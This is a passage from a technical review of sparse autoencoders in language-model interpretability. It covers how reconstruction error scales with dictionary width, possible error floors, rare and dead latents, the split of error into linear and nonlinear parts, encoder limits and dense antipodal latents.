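L(n,k) = A(k)·n^(−α(k)) + B(k)

where n is the width and L the error. The product A(k)·n^(−α(k)) is the part of the error that widening removes. The exponent α(k) sets the speed, since doubling the width multiplies this part by 2^(−α). B(k) is the floor, the error that would remain at any width. The fitted values for GPT-4, with natural logarithms, are

- A(k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26·ln k)
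- α(k) = 0.017 + 0.042·ln k
- B(k) = exp(−1.32 − 0.085·ln k)

The table gives the values that these formulas imply.

| k | A | α | Floor B | Error at 16,384 latents | Error at 131,072 latents | Floor's share of the error at 131,072 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.49 | 0.163 | 0.199 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 47% |
| 128 | 2.14 | 0.221 | 0.177 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 53% |
| 512 | 3.07 | 0.279 | 0.157 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 58% |

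Widening helps more when more latents are active. Halving the removable part of the error takes a dictionary 23 times wider at k = 128 and 71 times wider at k = 32. Increasing k 16-fold lowers the floor only from 0.20 to 0.16. If the floor is a real property of the activations, a dictionary of any width with this many active latents will leave a sixth to a fifth of their variance unexplained, and the strong claim fails for this layer.

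Gao and colleagues also fitted the error against training compute C, measured as a fraction of the compute used to train GPT-4. That fit is L = 0.09 + 0.056·C^(−0.084), so its floor is about half as high. The two floors need not agree, because the compute fit does not require convergence and includes much wider autoencoders, but the floor clearly depends on how one fits the curve. With an exponent of 0.084, halving the error above the floor takes about 3,800 times the compute.

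### Why the law has a floor

Gao and colleagues had not expected an error floor, but they added one because it improved the fit. Their tentative explanation is that activations consist of components ranging from highly structured to pure noise, and that error falls more slowly with width for the less structured ones.

As a noise baseline, autoencoders with k = 32 were trained on Gaussian data with 768 dimensions, the size of a GPT-2 small activation. Reconstruction error fell as a power of dictionary width, with an exponent of 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for GPT-2 small. Halving the error therefore takes a dictionary about 14 times wider for GPT-2 small and about 33 million times wider for the Gaussian data.

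The estimate for random directions in the previous section predicts nearly the same exponent as the Gaussian control. For 32 active latents in 768 dimensions, it gives an error of 0.70 with 16,384 random directions and 0.57 with a million, an exponent of 0.05. The error falls only because a larger set of directions contains some that lie closer to any given vector. GPT-2's exponent of 0.26 is about five times larger, which is good evidence that its activations have structure a dictionary can learn. The Gaussian had equal variance in every direction, which makes it a lenient control. Repeating the estimate with 200 dimensions to allow for this gives an exponent of about 0.09, still far below GPT-2's.

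If noise explains the curve, part of the error falls very slowly instead of staying at a fixed floor. With an exponent of 0.04, that part shrinks by 24 percent between 16 thousand and 16 million latents, so the constant B would only approximate it. B describes the curve over the measured widths and should not be taken literally as the error of an unlimited dictionary. The experiment shows only that noise could bend the curve. Other causes could too, and deciding between them requires examining what the leftover error consists of, which is the subject of the next section.

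### Two laws that agree over a narrow range

A law with a floor and a law without one can be almost indistinguishable at the widths people usually train. Take these two, with constants chosen for illustration:

- with a floor, L = 2.83·n^(−0.25) + 0.15
- without a floor, L = 1.65·n^(−0.146)

| Latents | Error with a floor | Error without a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 16 thousand | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 33 thousand | 0.360 | 0.362 |
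| 66 thousand | 0.327 | 0.327 |
| 1 million | 0.238 | 0.218 |
| 16 million | 0.194 | 0.145 |
| 1 billion | 0.166 | 0.079 |
| Unlimited | 0.150 | 0 |

Between 16 and 66 thousand latents the two laws differ by less than half a percent of the error, so a slightly worse learning rate in one run could hide the difference. At 16 million latents their predicted errors differ by 0.05, and at a billion one is twice the other. Results from the three smallest dictionaries alone are therefore not enough to tell whether 15 percent of the variance can never be reconstructed or whether a large enough dictionary could reconstruct all of it. The exponents also differ (0.25 and 0.146), even though the two laws describe nearly the same data.

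Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *The Geometric Wall*, where they fitted Gao's law to 844 autoencoders from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection for the models Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Most layers have autoencoders of only two widths, which are too few to determine a floor. Six layers have three or more widths, up to about a million latents, and three of those layers are in the 2B model. For these three, at k = 50, the fitted exponents were 0.12 to 0.23 without a floor and 0.38 to 0.40 with one. If there is no floor, halving the error would take a dictionary 20 to 320 times wider, depending on the layer. If there is a floor, a dictionary about six times wider would halve the error above it at all three layers, and the layers would differ mainly in their floors.

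Whether the fitted law includes a floor also affects comparisons between models. Zaher and colleagues note that at five sixths of the network's depth, their Gemma exponent without a floor is within about 0.03 of the 0.181 that Gao's law gives for GPT-4. But Gao's law includes a floor, and the Gemma exponents fitted with a floor are about twice as large.

Zaher and colleagues also compared the law with three alternatives, using a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. One alternative replaced the floor with a second, slowly falling power law. The version with a floor scored best at five of the six layers. That is some evidence for a floor, but the way they filtered the data weakens it. Before fitting, they discarded 9 of 212 points because the error rose with width and another 10 because the exponent was implausible or grew with width. A floor makes the exponent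 shrink as the dictionary widens, so discarding points where it grew removes evidence against a floor. The discarded points were mostly at the two largest widths, where the laws differ most. They leave open whether the floor would persist at unlimited width.

### Rare features

A dictionary can also improve slowly because most features are rare. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and examined which concepts had a latent of their own. A concept's frequency in the training text predicted this well. A concept was more likely than not to have a latent once its frequency reached roughly one divided by the number of live latents (those that still activate). The largest autoencoder had about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was around one occurrence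 in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live latents.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 percent of them in their largest dictionary. So a missing latent does not mean that the model lacks the concept.

The frequency rule follows from the training objective. Squared error is averaged over tokens, so a latent reduces it by roughly the frequency of its feature times the feature's squared strength. When latents are scarce, training favors the ones that reduce the average error most. This would happen whether or not the activations were sparse sums, so the finding is better evidence about how autoencoders allocate latents than about how the model stores concepts.

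Rare features can keep the error high for a long time without any floor. Suppose that there are a billion features at right angles with equal strengths, and that the i-th most common one occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/i, as words in a language roughly do. A dictionary that learns the n most common features leaves a share of the variance equal to

1 − H(n)/H(10⁹), where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n

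The error is 52 percent at 16 thousand latents, 32 percent at 1 million and 19 percent at 16 million. The last figure matches, to two digits, the error of the law with a floor in the table above, even though here the activations have no dense part and a dictionary of a billion latents would reconstruct them fully. If 20 features are active on an average token, the n-th most common feature occurs on a share 0.94/n of tokens. The frequency of the rarest feature in the dictionary is therefore inversely proportional to the dictionary's width, which is the pattern that Templeton and colleagues found.

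Unlike the measured curves, the error curve in the example does not flatten. Each tenfold widening of the dictionary removes the same 11 percent of the total variance, which is a growing fraction of the error that remains. A frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+a) would give a pure power law with exponent a, which does not flatten either. Rare features could produce an apparent floor only if frequencies fell off more slowly among rare features than among common ones, or if training missed a growing share of the rare ones. The latter is plausible, because a feature that occurs once in a billion tokens appears only about 40 times in the 40 billion tokens that Gao and colleagues used for their largest autoencoder.

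Gao and colleagues found that, with k held at 32, larger models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell with a smaller exponent as the dictionary grew. This could be because larger models represent a greater number of rare concepts or because they store more of their information densely.

### Unfinished training and dead latents

Insufficient training raises the error most at large widths, so it bends the curve as an error floor would. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grows as about n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. An autoencoder with 16 million latents therefore needs about 23 times as many tokens as one with 131,072. The team lacked the compute to train their 16-million-latent autoencoder to convergence, so they left it out of the series of converged autoencoders. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from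 GPT-4*, a summary for a general audience, describes the method as having "smooth and predictable scaling", but at the largest width that description relies on this unconverged autoencoder.

An autoencoder is undertrained if its error is higher than that of a narrower one at the same L0, because the wider dictionary could contain the narrower one and leave the extra latents off. Zaher and colleagues found that in the first two layers of Gemma 2 9B, the autoencoder with about 128,000 latents had a higher error than the one with 16,000 at k = 50.

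Recent public collections have not solved this problem. He, Wang and colleagues released autoencoders for three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). On the 1.7B model, they evaluated widths of 16 thousand and 65 thousand at target L0 values of 80 and 160. On the outputs of attention layers, the wider dictionaries preserved the model's performance less consistently, and at one early layer they also explained relatively little variance. He, Wang and colleagues suggest that the wider dictionaries split features into less consistent pieces or were harder to optimise. The collection has millions of latents, but two widths per layer are too few to show whether reconstruction error has a floor.

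Dead latents, which have stopped activating, make a dictionary smaller than its nominal width. In the three autoencoders from Templeton and colleagues, about 2, 35 and 65 percent of the latents were dead. From the smallest to the largest, the nominal width rose 32-fold but the number of live latents rose only about 11-fold. If the error fell with an exponent of 0.20 in the number of live latents, its exponent in nominal width would be 0.14 across these three autoencoders. It would still be 0.20 across smaller dictionaries with few dead latents. A plot of error against nominal width that included all these dictionaries would therefore become less steep at about a million latents, even if the error had no floor.

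Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 percent of latents died without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7 percent at 16 million latents by starting the encoder as a copy of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to predict the leftover error. Other design choices also affect how fast error falls with width. At an L0 of 128, error fell faster for TopK autoencoders than for ReLU ones trained on the same activations. At k = 512 in GPT-2 small, where activations have 768 dimensions, error became much less sensitive to width because the autoencoders learned latents that are active on many tokens.

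### Units of error

To test whether a floor in explained variance matters to the model, researchers substitute the reconstruction for the activation and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. When Gao and colleagues did this with the 16-million-latent autoencoder, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. The same autoencoder scores 98.2 percent on another common scale, where 0 means replacing the activation with zeros and 100 means leaving it intact. Even a flawed reconstruction can score high on this scale because zeroing the residual stream is so destructive. The comparison with a weaker model suggests that the leftover error contains information GPT-4 uses, although some of that error would disappear with longer training.

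When Gao and colleagues widened the dictionary at a fixed L0, prediction loss fell with reconstruction error along a clean power law. This relation does not hold in every setting. On Qwen3, He and colleagues found that raising L0 had little effect on explained variance but usually preserved more of the model's performance. In GPT-2 small, activations at the first position in a text are unusually easy to reconstruct, yet replacing them damages predictions more than at other positions.

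The scaling of the activations determines which errors count most in training. If one direction is stretched by a factor of 100 and another is left alone, errors that were equal before the stretching differ by a factor of 10,000 in the squared error, so training concentrates on the stretched direction. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) studies this effect near the last layer, where a model stretches some directions more than others as it converts its activation into output scores. On three language models, autoencoders trained without the stretching reconstructed the unstretched activations better in all 18 settings, while those trained with it reconstructed the output scores better in 17 of the 18. In a related test, longer training shrank the gap between the two methods from 0.0198 to 0.0016. The paper did not vary dictionary width to fit a scaling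 law, but its results mean that an error floor measured in one set of coordinates may have a different size in another.

Studies also normalize reconstruction error differently. Gao and colleagues report FVU, while Zaher and colleagues divide each token's error by the squared length of its activation and drop the most extreme 5 percent of tokens at each end. If the mean activation accounts for half the average squared length, an FVU of 0.20 corresponds to about 0.10 on Zaher and colleagues' scale. The error floors for GPT-4 and Gemma are therefore not directly comparable. Gao and colleagues also used passages of only 64 tokens and found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct, so their error at a given width would probably be higher on longer texts.

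## Splitting the reconstruction error into linear and nonlinear parts

Curves of error against width measure how much of an activation an autoencoder misses. To learn what the missed part consists of, Engels and colleagues studied the error vector e = x − x̂, the activation minus its reconstruction. They call this error dark matter, and they measured how much of it a linear regression can predict from x. If an autoencoder misses whole directions, those directions are still in x, and a matrix may be able to recover them.

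### Two regressions on the error

They used public autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large text collection, and dropped the first 200 tokens of each because autoencoders reconstruct early tokens more easily. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted the regressions on 150,000 of these and scored them on the rest by R², the share of variance that the regression predicts.

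The first regression predicts the squared length of the error, ‖e‖², from a single dot product a·x. The reported R² is between 70 and 95 percent. Across layers, it is lower in the first few and falls steeply in the last few. For the autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, the full activation predicted the error's length better than the activation's length, the number of active latents or the model's own loss did. The token's identity alone also did worse, except in the first few layers.

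The second regression predicts the whole error vector from the activation x with a matrix B. Its R² ranges from 15 to 72 percent and falls as the dictionary widens or L0 rises. Reconstructions in the Gemma collection are about 10 percent shorter than the activations, but B does more than restore the missing length. If it only did that, Bx would point along x, with a cosine similarity near 1, whereas the measured similarity was about 0.5.

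The matrix divides the error into a linear part, Bx, and a nonlinear part, e − Bx. The nonlinear FVU is the share of the activation's variance that remains unexplained after adding Bx to the reconstruction:

nonlinear FVU = 1 − R²(x, x̂ + Bx)

If the autoencoder has an FVU of 0.20 and B predicts half the variance of the error, the nonlinear FVU is 0.20 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.10. This is exact if R² pools the variance of all dimensions, but approximate for the figures from Engels and colleagues, who average R² over dimensions. The table continues the example with made-up numbers for a narrower and a wider dictionary.

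| Dictionary | Total FVU | R² of the error vector | Linear part | Nonlinear part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Medium | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Wide | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Engels and colleagues found that at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear FVU at a fixed L0 stayed roughly constant while the dictionary widened by more than an order of magnitude. All the improvement therefore came from the linear part. At the other layers they examined, the nonlinear FVU fell somewhat with width, though the public collection has too few autoencoders there to be sure.

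They also predicted a large autoencoder's squared error on each token by multiplying a smaller one's squared error on that token by a single constant. The predictions were good and worsened only gradually as the difference in size grew, so large autoencoders mostly have high error on the same tokens as small ones. In a sample of 100 tokens, widening the dictionary made the linear part of the error smaller but left the nonlinear part about the same size.

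If the nonlinear part is constant, widening the dictionary will never remove it. Engels and colleagues extrapolated the total error by fitting a power law plus a floor, and the floor lay above the nonlinear part. If that floor is right, some linear error would remain at any width, but the data at these widths determine the floor poorly.

### The score that noise would get

An R² of 0.5 is less surprising than it looks, because even structureless activations give a positive score. Suppose that the activations have mean zero and total variance 1, and that the autoencoder's FVU is F. Training makes the error roughly uncorrelated with the reconstruction, since otherwise rescaling the reconstruction would lower the error. The average of e·x is then the average of e·e, which is F. Predicting e by F times x leaves a squared error of

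F − 2F² + F² = F − F²

and that is an R² of F. The best matrix does at least as well, so an autoencoder with an FVU of 0.20 scores at least 0.20 whatever the activations are like. For a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, the minimum is also the best possible score.

The minimum also applies to sparse data. Suppose the activations are sparse sums of independent features spread evenly over all directions, and the autoencoder reconstructs some features perfectly and misses the rest, which account for a share F of the variance. R² is again F and the nonlinear FVU is F(1 − F), even though the error consists entirely of linear features. A matrix can't separate the missed features from the learned ones because they occupy the same dimensions.

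Engels and colleagues report a similar result in an appendix. They built artificial activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at a time, and imitated an autoencoder by leaving some directions out. Without noise, they expected the reconstruction plus the linear prediction to explain the same share of the variance however many directions they left out. Instead, the share followed a parabola that was lowest in the middle, as F(1 − F) predicts. They attribute the mismatch to random directions being a poor stand-in for activations.

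The test worked better on vectors built from the latents of a real autoencoder. The researchers treated an autoencoder's reconstructions as the true activations, passed them through the autoencoder again and removed some of its latents. They then added noise to the input, to imitate a dense component, and to the output, to imitate the autoencoder's mistakes. The nonlinear part had a correlation of 0.90 with the output noise and only 0.14 with the input noise. The split can therefore separate missed directions from mistakes if the missed directions lie mostly outside the space spanned by the learned ones. This is an extra assumption about activations that superposition does not imply.

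Independent missed features would not produce a constant nonlinear part either, because F(1 − F) falls with width, from 0.19 to 0.16 to 0.13 across the table's three dictionaries. The constant nonlinear part at the middle layers is therefore evidence that features the autoencoder has yet to learn do not explain all of it.

### Why a sparse sum has a predictable length

Engels and colleagues use the regression on length as a test of sparse structure. The argument starts with an activation that is a sum of features at right angles,

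x = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + …

where the y's are directions of length one and the w's are strengths, most of them zero. The squared length of x is then w₁² + w₂² + … . A probe vector a = b₁y₁ + b₂y₂ + … gives a·x = b₁w₁ + b₂w₂ + … . If feature i has strength sᵢ whenever it is active, setting bᵢ = sᵢ makes bᵢwᵢ equal to wᵢ² both when the feature is off and when it is on. The probe predicts the squared length perfectly.

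For example, if the features have strengths 1, 2 and 3, the probe is y₁ + 2y₂ + 3y₃. It returns 4 + 9 = 13 on an activation containing the second and third features, which is the activation's squared length. It returns 1 on an activation containing only the first feature.

If strengths vary, the prediction is worse but still good. For rare features with strengths uniform between 0 and 1, R² is 15/16, or 0.94. For strengths that each follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1, Engels and colleagues report a correlation of 0.73. This seems to be an arithmetic error, because their expression equals 6/√44, or 0.90, which gives an R² of 0.82.

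The argument is weaker for features in superposition because their directions are not orthogonal. Engels and colleagues say it should still hold approximately if the directions are nearly orthogonal and the features seldom occur together. They trained a probe on an autoencoder's reconstructions, which are sums of known directions. The probe's dot product with each latent roughly matched that latent's average strength, as the derivation predicts.

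But near-orthogonality of each pair isn't enough when there are many more features than dimensions, because the probe has to recover the values of all the features from only d numbers. For m independent features with random directions, equal frequencies and equal strengths, R² is about d/m, or 4 percent for 100,000 features in 4,000 dimensions. Unequal frequencies raise R², because the probe can fit the common features more closely.

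A sum of sparse features can therefore fail the test, and dense data can pass it. A Gaussian with mean zero does fail. For every point x there is an equally likely point −x with the same length, so no dot product with x can predict the length, and R² is 0. Adding a constant vector μ changes the result. If the Gaussian part is g, the squared length is

‖μ‖² + 2μ·g + ‖g‖²

and the middle term is linear in the activation. With equal variance in every direction and total variance V,

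R² = 2‖μ‖² / (2‖μ‖² + V)

which is 0.67 when ‖μ‖² equals V and 0.95 when it is ten times V. So a completely dense vector with a large mean passes easily.

This matters because Engels and colleagues found that the squared length of x itself is almost perfectly predictable and called the result reassuring for the linear representation hypothesis. The reassurance is weak because activations with a large mean and no sparse features would produce the same result, while a sparse sum of many random directions would not.

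Errors have a mean near zero, but a probe that takes the activation x as input can still predict their squared length even if they contain no features. Suppose the error is pure Gaussian noise whose average squared length is 1 on prose and 3 on computer code. In thousands of dimensions, the squared length of such noise stays within a few percent of its average. If the activation has a direction that indicates code, a probe along it predicts the error's squared length with an R² above 0.99. A high R² therefore shows that the activation carries information about which tokens are hard to reconstruct, but not that the error is made of features.

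### Do the two parts differ?

Engels and colleagues describe the error as the sum of features the autoencoder has not learned, a dense component, and "introduced error", the published version's abstract's term for mistakes in the autoencoder's estimates of the features it has learned. They propose that the linear part is mostly the unlearned features and the dense component, and that the nonlinear part is mostly introduced error. They compare the two parts in several experiments.

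They applied the length test to each part for 329 autoencoders and found that the length of the nonlinear part was notably less predictable than that of the linear part. They infer that the nonlinear part is not a sparse sum of linear features. The test tracks sparsity only loosely, so this evidence is at most suggestive.

Training new autoencoders on the error gives more direct evidence. The experiment used an autoencoder with 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 60 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where the linear and nonlinear parts of the error are about equally large. A new autoencoder was trained on each part until it converged, after about 100 million tokens. The new autoencoders left about 59% of the variance unexplained in the nonlinear part and 54% in the linear part. In an automated interpretability test, latents trained on the linear part scored about five percentage points higher than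 those trained on the nonlinear part.

Both differences favour the proposal, but they are small. If the linear part were mostly ordinary features not yet learned, one might expect a new autoencoder to reconstruct much more than 46 percent of it. The result doesn't show whether rare features or a dense component dominates, because rare features would be hard to learn from 100 million tokens and a dense component would be hard to learn from any number.

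To see whether the model uses both parts of the error, they replaced the activation with the reconstruction plus one part and measured how much of the lost prediction accuracy returned. Each part restored accuracy roughly in proportion to its size, with the linear part perhaps restoring slightly more than its size would predict. The nonlinear part therefore affects the model's predictions. But adding it back moves the activation closer to the original wherever that part came from, so it could restore accuracy either because it contains information or because it cancels the autoencoder's mistakes.

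Engels and colleagues also tried to predict the error from autoencoders on the components that feed into layer 20, which are the previous layer's residual stream and the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers. Each predicted between 4 and 14 percent of the nonlinear part. A linear map from the reconstruction at layer 20 predicted 50 percent of it. The authors warn that this figure partly results from using the reconstruction to define the nonlinear part.

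### How much of the error the encoder makes

If the sparse autoencoder introduces the nonlinear part of the error, the encoder is a plausible source. It has to find the right latents in one step, and O'Neill and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that one step is not enough. The amortisation gap is the difference between the codes the encoder produces and the best sparse codes, which could be found by optimising the codes separately for each input.

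The proof concerns N features in M dimensions, where M is smaller than N but large enough for compressed sensing to recover the codes, and at least two features are active on some inputs. The gap comes from a limit on rank. A latent's value is a linear function of the activation, passed through a nonlinearity. For that value to equal its own feature's strength whenever the feature is active, regardless of which other feature is present or how strong it is, the latent's encoder row must have a dot product of zero with every other feature's direction. If this held for all N latents, the products of encoder rows and feature directions would form an N × N identity matrix, which has rank N. But the rows and directions have only M dimensions, so the rank cannot exceed M. The nonlinearity can switch off latents that should be inactive, but it can't correct the values of active ones.

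The theorem shows that the gap is not zero but does not give its size. O'Neill and Klindt measured it on synthetic data with 8 dimensions and 16 features, three of which were active. When they gave every method the true dictionary, an encoder with an extra hidden layer produced codes whose correlation with the true ones was nearly 10 percent higher than an ordinary encoder's, and optimising each code separately did better still. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, the encoder with the extra layer and full sparse coding, which optimises every code during training, found dictionaries about 10 percent better than the ordinary encoder's.

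O'Neill and Klindt trained two autoencoders with 16,896 latents on layer 9 of GPT-2 small, one with an ordinary encoder and one whose encoder had a hidden layer of 4,224 units. At about 40 active latents, the hidden layer reduced the normalised error from 0.062 to 0.051, or by 18 percent, and the two sets of latents were about equally interpretable in an automated test. The five-step encoder that Nelson and colleagues used on Pythia-160M gave a similar reduction. O'Neill and Klindt used an L1 penalty, which shrinks the codes, so some of their improvement might disappear with TopK or JumpReLU.

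Engels and colleagues ran a narrower test of how much the encoder contributes to the error. They kept the trained dictionary and recomputed the codes with gradient pursuit, a greedy algorithm that selects latents one at a time and readjusts all the strengths. It used as many latents on each token as the original encoder. The total error fell by 3 to 5 percent, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. If the encoder were causing the nonlinear error, better codes should have reduced it.

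The frozen dictionary may explain why the gain was smaller than in the other two experiments. A dictionary trained with a weak encoder may be adapted to that encoder, and optimising the codes at inference time can't correct faults in the dictionary's directions, such as composite latents and absorption. Gradient pursuit also doesn't guarantee the best code. So the experiment makes it unlikely that the one-step encoder alone causes most of the nonlinear error, but error introduced by a bad dictionary remains a possible cause.

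### Unlearned features or a dense subspace

The linear part is easier to explain, because two accounts fit it. It could consist of many rare features, or it could be a dense component. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) supports the first account. It applies the same split to autoencoders trained only on clinical text, using Gemma 2 9B. These left a smaller error than the general-purpose Gemma Scope autoencoders, and less of it was linearly predictable. A dictionary that doesn't have to cover every subject apparently has room for directions that the general one missed, and those directions leave the linear part. But clinical text may also vary in fewer dimensions than general text, in which case a dictionary of the same size could cover a dense component better too.

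On the other account, the linear part is a subspace that is active on every token, which sparse codes capture poorly. A theorem in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) covers activations that have one strong direction plus a remainder spread evenly over k dimensions, encoded with a dictionary of perpendicular directions. A code with K active latents recovers the strong direction, but the share of the remainder it captures is at most on the order of K·log k/k. For 10 latents and 1,000 dimensions, this is about 7 percent, ignoring the constant factor. An autoencoder with a fixed number of active latents therefore does better to use them on strong features than on the dense subspace.

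If the autoencoder ignores a subspace and the learned features mostly avoid it, that subspace ends up in the linear part of the error, because a single matrix can project the activation onto it. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a small dense channel to the autoencoder for this reason. In principle, widening the dictionary can distinguish a dense subspace from unlearned features, because it should remove the unlearned features from the error and leave the subspace. In Gemma the linear part does shrink with width, so some of it consists of learnable directions. We can again only extrapolate how much would remain at unlimited width.

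### Are the errors worse than random ones?

Researchers also debate how much harm the errors do, which is a separate question from what they are made of. In 2024, Wes Gurnee compared the errors of GPT-2 small's autoencoders with isotropic random vectors. The errors looked unusually harmful by comparison, and he called them pathological. If he was right, the autoencoders were missing something especially important to the model, and a low squared error would be a misleading measure of their quality.

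Experiments on the same model suggest why perturbations in isotropic directions had too little effect to be a fair comparison. Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, measured the plateaus around real activations. In their examples, rotating a real activation by up to about 40 degrees barely changed the output, but the output began to change immediately when they rotated artificial activations drawn from a Gaussian. They attribute this to noise suppression. A model that stores features in superposition needs to suppress weak signals from inactive features, and a random perturbation spreads over so many features that it changes each one only slightly. They also found that perturbations with equal variance in all directions have much less effect than ones that match the covariance of real activations.

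*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* therefore reran Gurnee's comparison with a different baseline, which moves the activation along the difference between two other activations. These are either real activations or samples from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as real ones. Because neither is the activation under test, this baseline avoids the subtraction flaw in earlier ones. Heimersheim, an author of both studies, later said this flaw had lowered his confidence in his earlier results about which directions are sensitive, and that it may largely explain them.

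Across about two million tokens, the two new baselines had nearly the same effect, and the effect of reconstruction errors was generally close to both. At layer 6 the match was close for autoencoders of every L0 tested. At other layers it varied considerably, and the paper does not explain why. Part of Gurnee's effect may therefore remain at some layers, but reconstruction errors as a whole no longer look pathological.

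Reconstruction errors do more harm than isotropic noise because they lie in directions where activations vary. Both unlearned features and a dense subspace would lie in those directions, so the comparison rules out only the possibility that the errors are isotropic noise.

Autoencoders can also make larger squared errors that affect the model's output less. This happens when they are trained end to end, to preserve the model's predictions as well as or instead of the activation. When the researchers scaled up those errors, the output changed little until they reached a length of about 50, and then it changed abruptly. For comparison, two activations at this layer are about 82 apart on average. FVU can therefore be high because the autoencoder discards variance that the model does not need.

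### Information left in the residual

Even if the errors are not unusually harmful, they can contain specific information about the input. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (ICML 2026) tested whether activations can be used to detect which documents a model was fine-tuned on. It trained separate detectors on the reconstruction and on the reconstruction error, or residual. In controlled experiments on Pythia models, detection from the reconstruction was weaker, and detectors trained on the residual recovered much of the lost signal. Detection worked better from the residual than from the reconstruction in all ten combinations of model and autoencoder tested, across six model families. Differences in length, vocabulary or activation size did not explain this.

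A dictionary would probably miss evidence that a model has seen a particular document, since each document is rare and a latent for it would hardly lower the average error. It would also miss this evidence if the evidence consisted of many weak traces spread over a dense subspace, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Either way, deleting latents to remove unwanted knowledge from a model may leave evidence of that knowledge in the part of the activations that the dictionary does not reconstruct.

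## Latents that are active on a large share of tokens

If activations have a dense part, an autoencoder may represent some of it instead of leaving it all in the reconstruction error. It may give strong dense directions their own latents, which will be active on many tokens. Researchers regularly find such latents, and usually call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10 percent of tokens. They disagree about whether dense latents reflect something in the model or are a by-product of training the autoencoder.

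### What a dense latent costs

L0 is the sum of the latents' activation frequencies, so a latent that is active on half of all tokens adds 0.5 to it. In an autoencoder with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 60, the average latent is active on 0.37 percent of tokens, so the dense latent adds as much to L0 as 137 average ones. Such latents are unexpected because sparse autoencoders are penalized for every active latent and assume that features are rare.

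Latents that are active on many tokens are less odd given the training objective. An L0 penalty adds λ to the loss for each activation, however common the latent is. If a latent is at right angles to the others and has strength s on some token, activating it lowers the squared error by s², so the total loss falls whenever s² exceeds λ. *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the penalty is proportional to the mean frequency across latents and does not depend on how the frequencies are spread. For example, a hundred latents that are each active on 1 percent of tokens have an L0 of 1, and so do fifty such latents plus one that is active on half of all tokens. TopK has the same property because it fixes only the number of latents active on each token.

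A strong dense signal in the activations should produce dense latents even if training works perfectly. But the objective also keeps any dense latent that helps reconstruction, whether or not it matches something the model represents.

### How common they are

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) compared TopK, JumpReLU and Gated autoencoders on Gemma 2 9B. Gated autoencoders, like JumpReLU ones, have a threshold, but they use a different training loss. TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders consistently had more latents active on over 10 percent of tokens than Gated ones did, and very sparse autoencoders had almost none. Even at the highest L0, fewer than 0.06 percent of latents were this dense, which would be fewer than 79 in a dictionary of 131,072, a common size.

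Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly of Anthropic (2024) used lower thresholds in an informal comparison.

| Autoencoder | L0 | Latents active on more than 1% of tokens | Latents active on more than 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 20 | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| TopK, k = 50 | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 38 | 13 | 360 |

TopK autoencoders had about five times as many frequent latents at k = 50 as at k = 20. At k = 100, dozens of latents were active on more than 10 percent of tokens, and most had no clear interpretation. Cunningham and Conerly considered dense latents "pathological at high values of L0" and recommended sparser autoencoders. Setting L0 too high might have produced these bad latents, as it did in the synthetic data.

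*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) examined the Gemma Scope autoencoders for every layer of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 16,000 latents. The share of dense latents was stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rose in the last two layers. At the last layer, 21 latents of one kind make up 20 percent of the dense latents, which implies about 105 dense latents in total, or 0.6 percent of the dictionary. Each is active on more than a tenth of tokens, so on average at least ten of them are active on each token.

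### Pairs of opposite latents

Many dense latents come in antipodal pairs, meaning that two latents point in nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues measure this with a score for each latent i:

sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) · cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

where e is a latent's encoder row and d its decoder direction. Suppose that latent A has (1, 0) for both, and latent B has the encoder row (−0.8, 0.6) and the decoder direction (−0.96, 0.28). The two cosines are −0.8 and −0.96, and their product is 0.77. If no other latent gives a higher product with A, then A's score is 0.77. A score above 0.9 requires both cosines to be stronger than 0.9 in size. Two near-copies of one latent would also score high, but Sun and colleagues found no such copies.

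Most dense latents, especially those active on more than 30 percent of tokens, scored above 0.9. The pattern also appeared in TopK autoencoders for GPT-2 and Gemma and at an earlier layer of Gemma.

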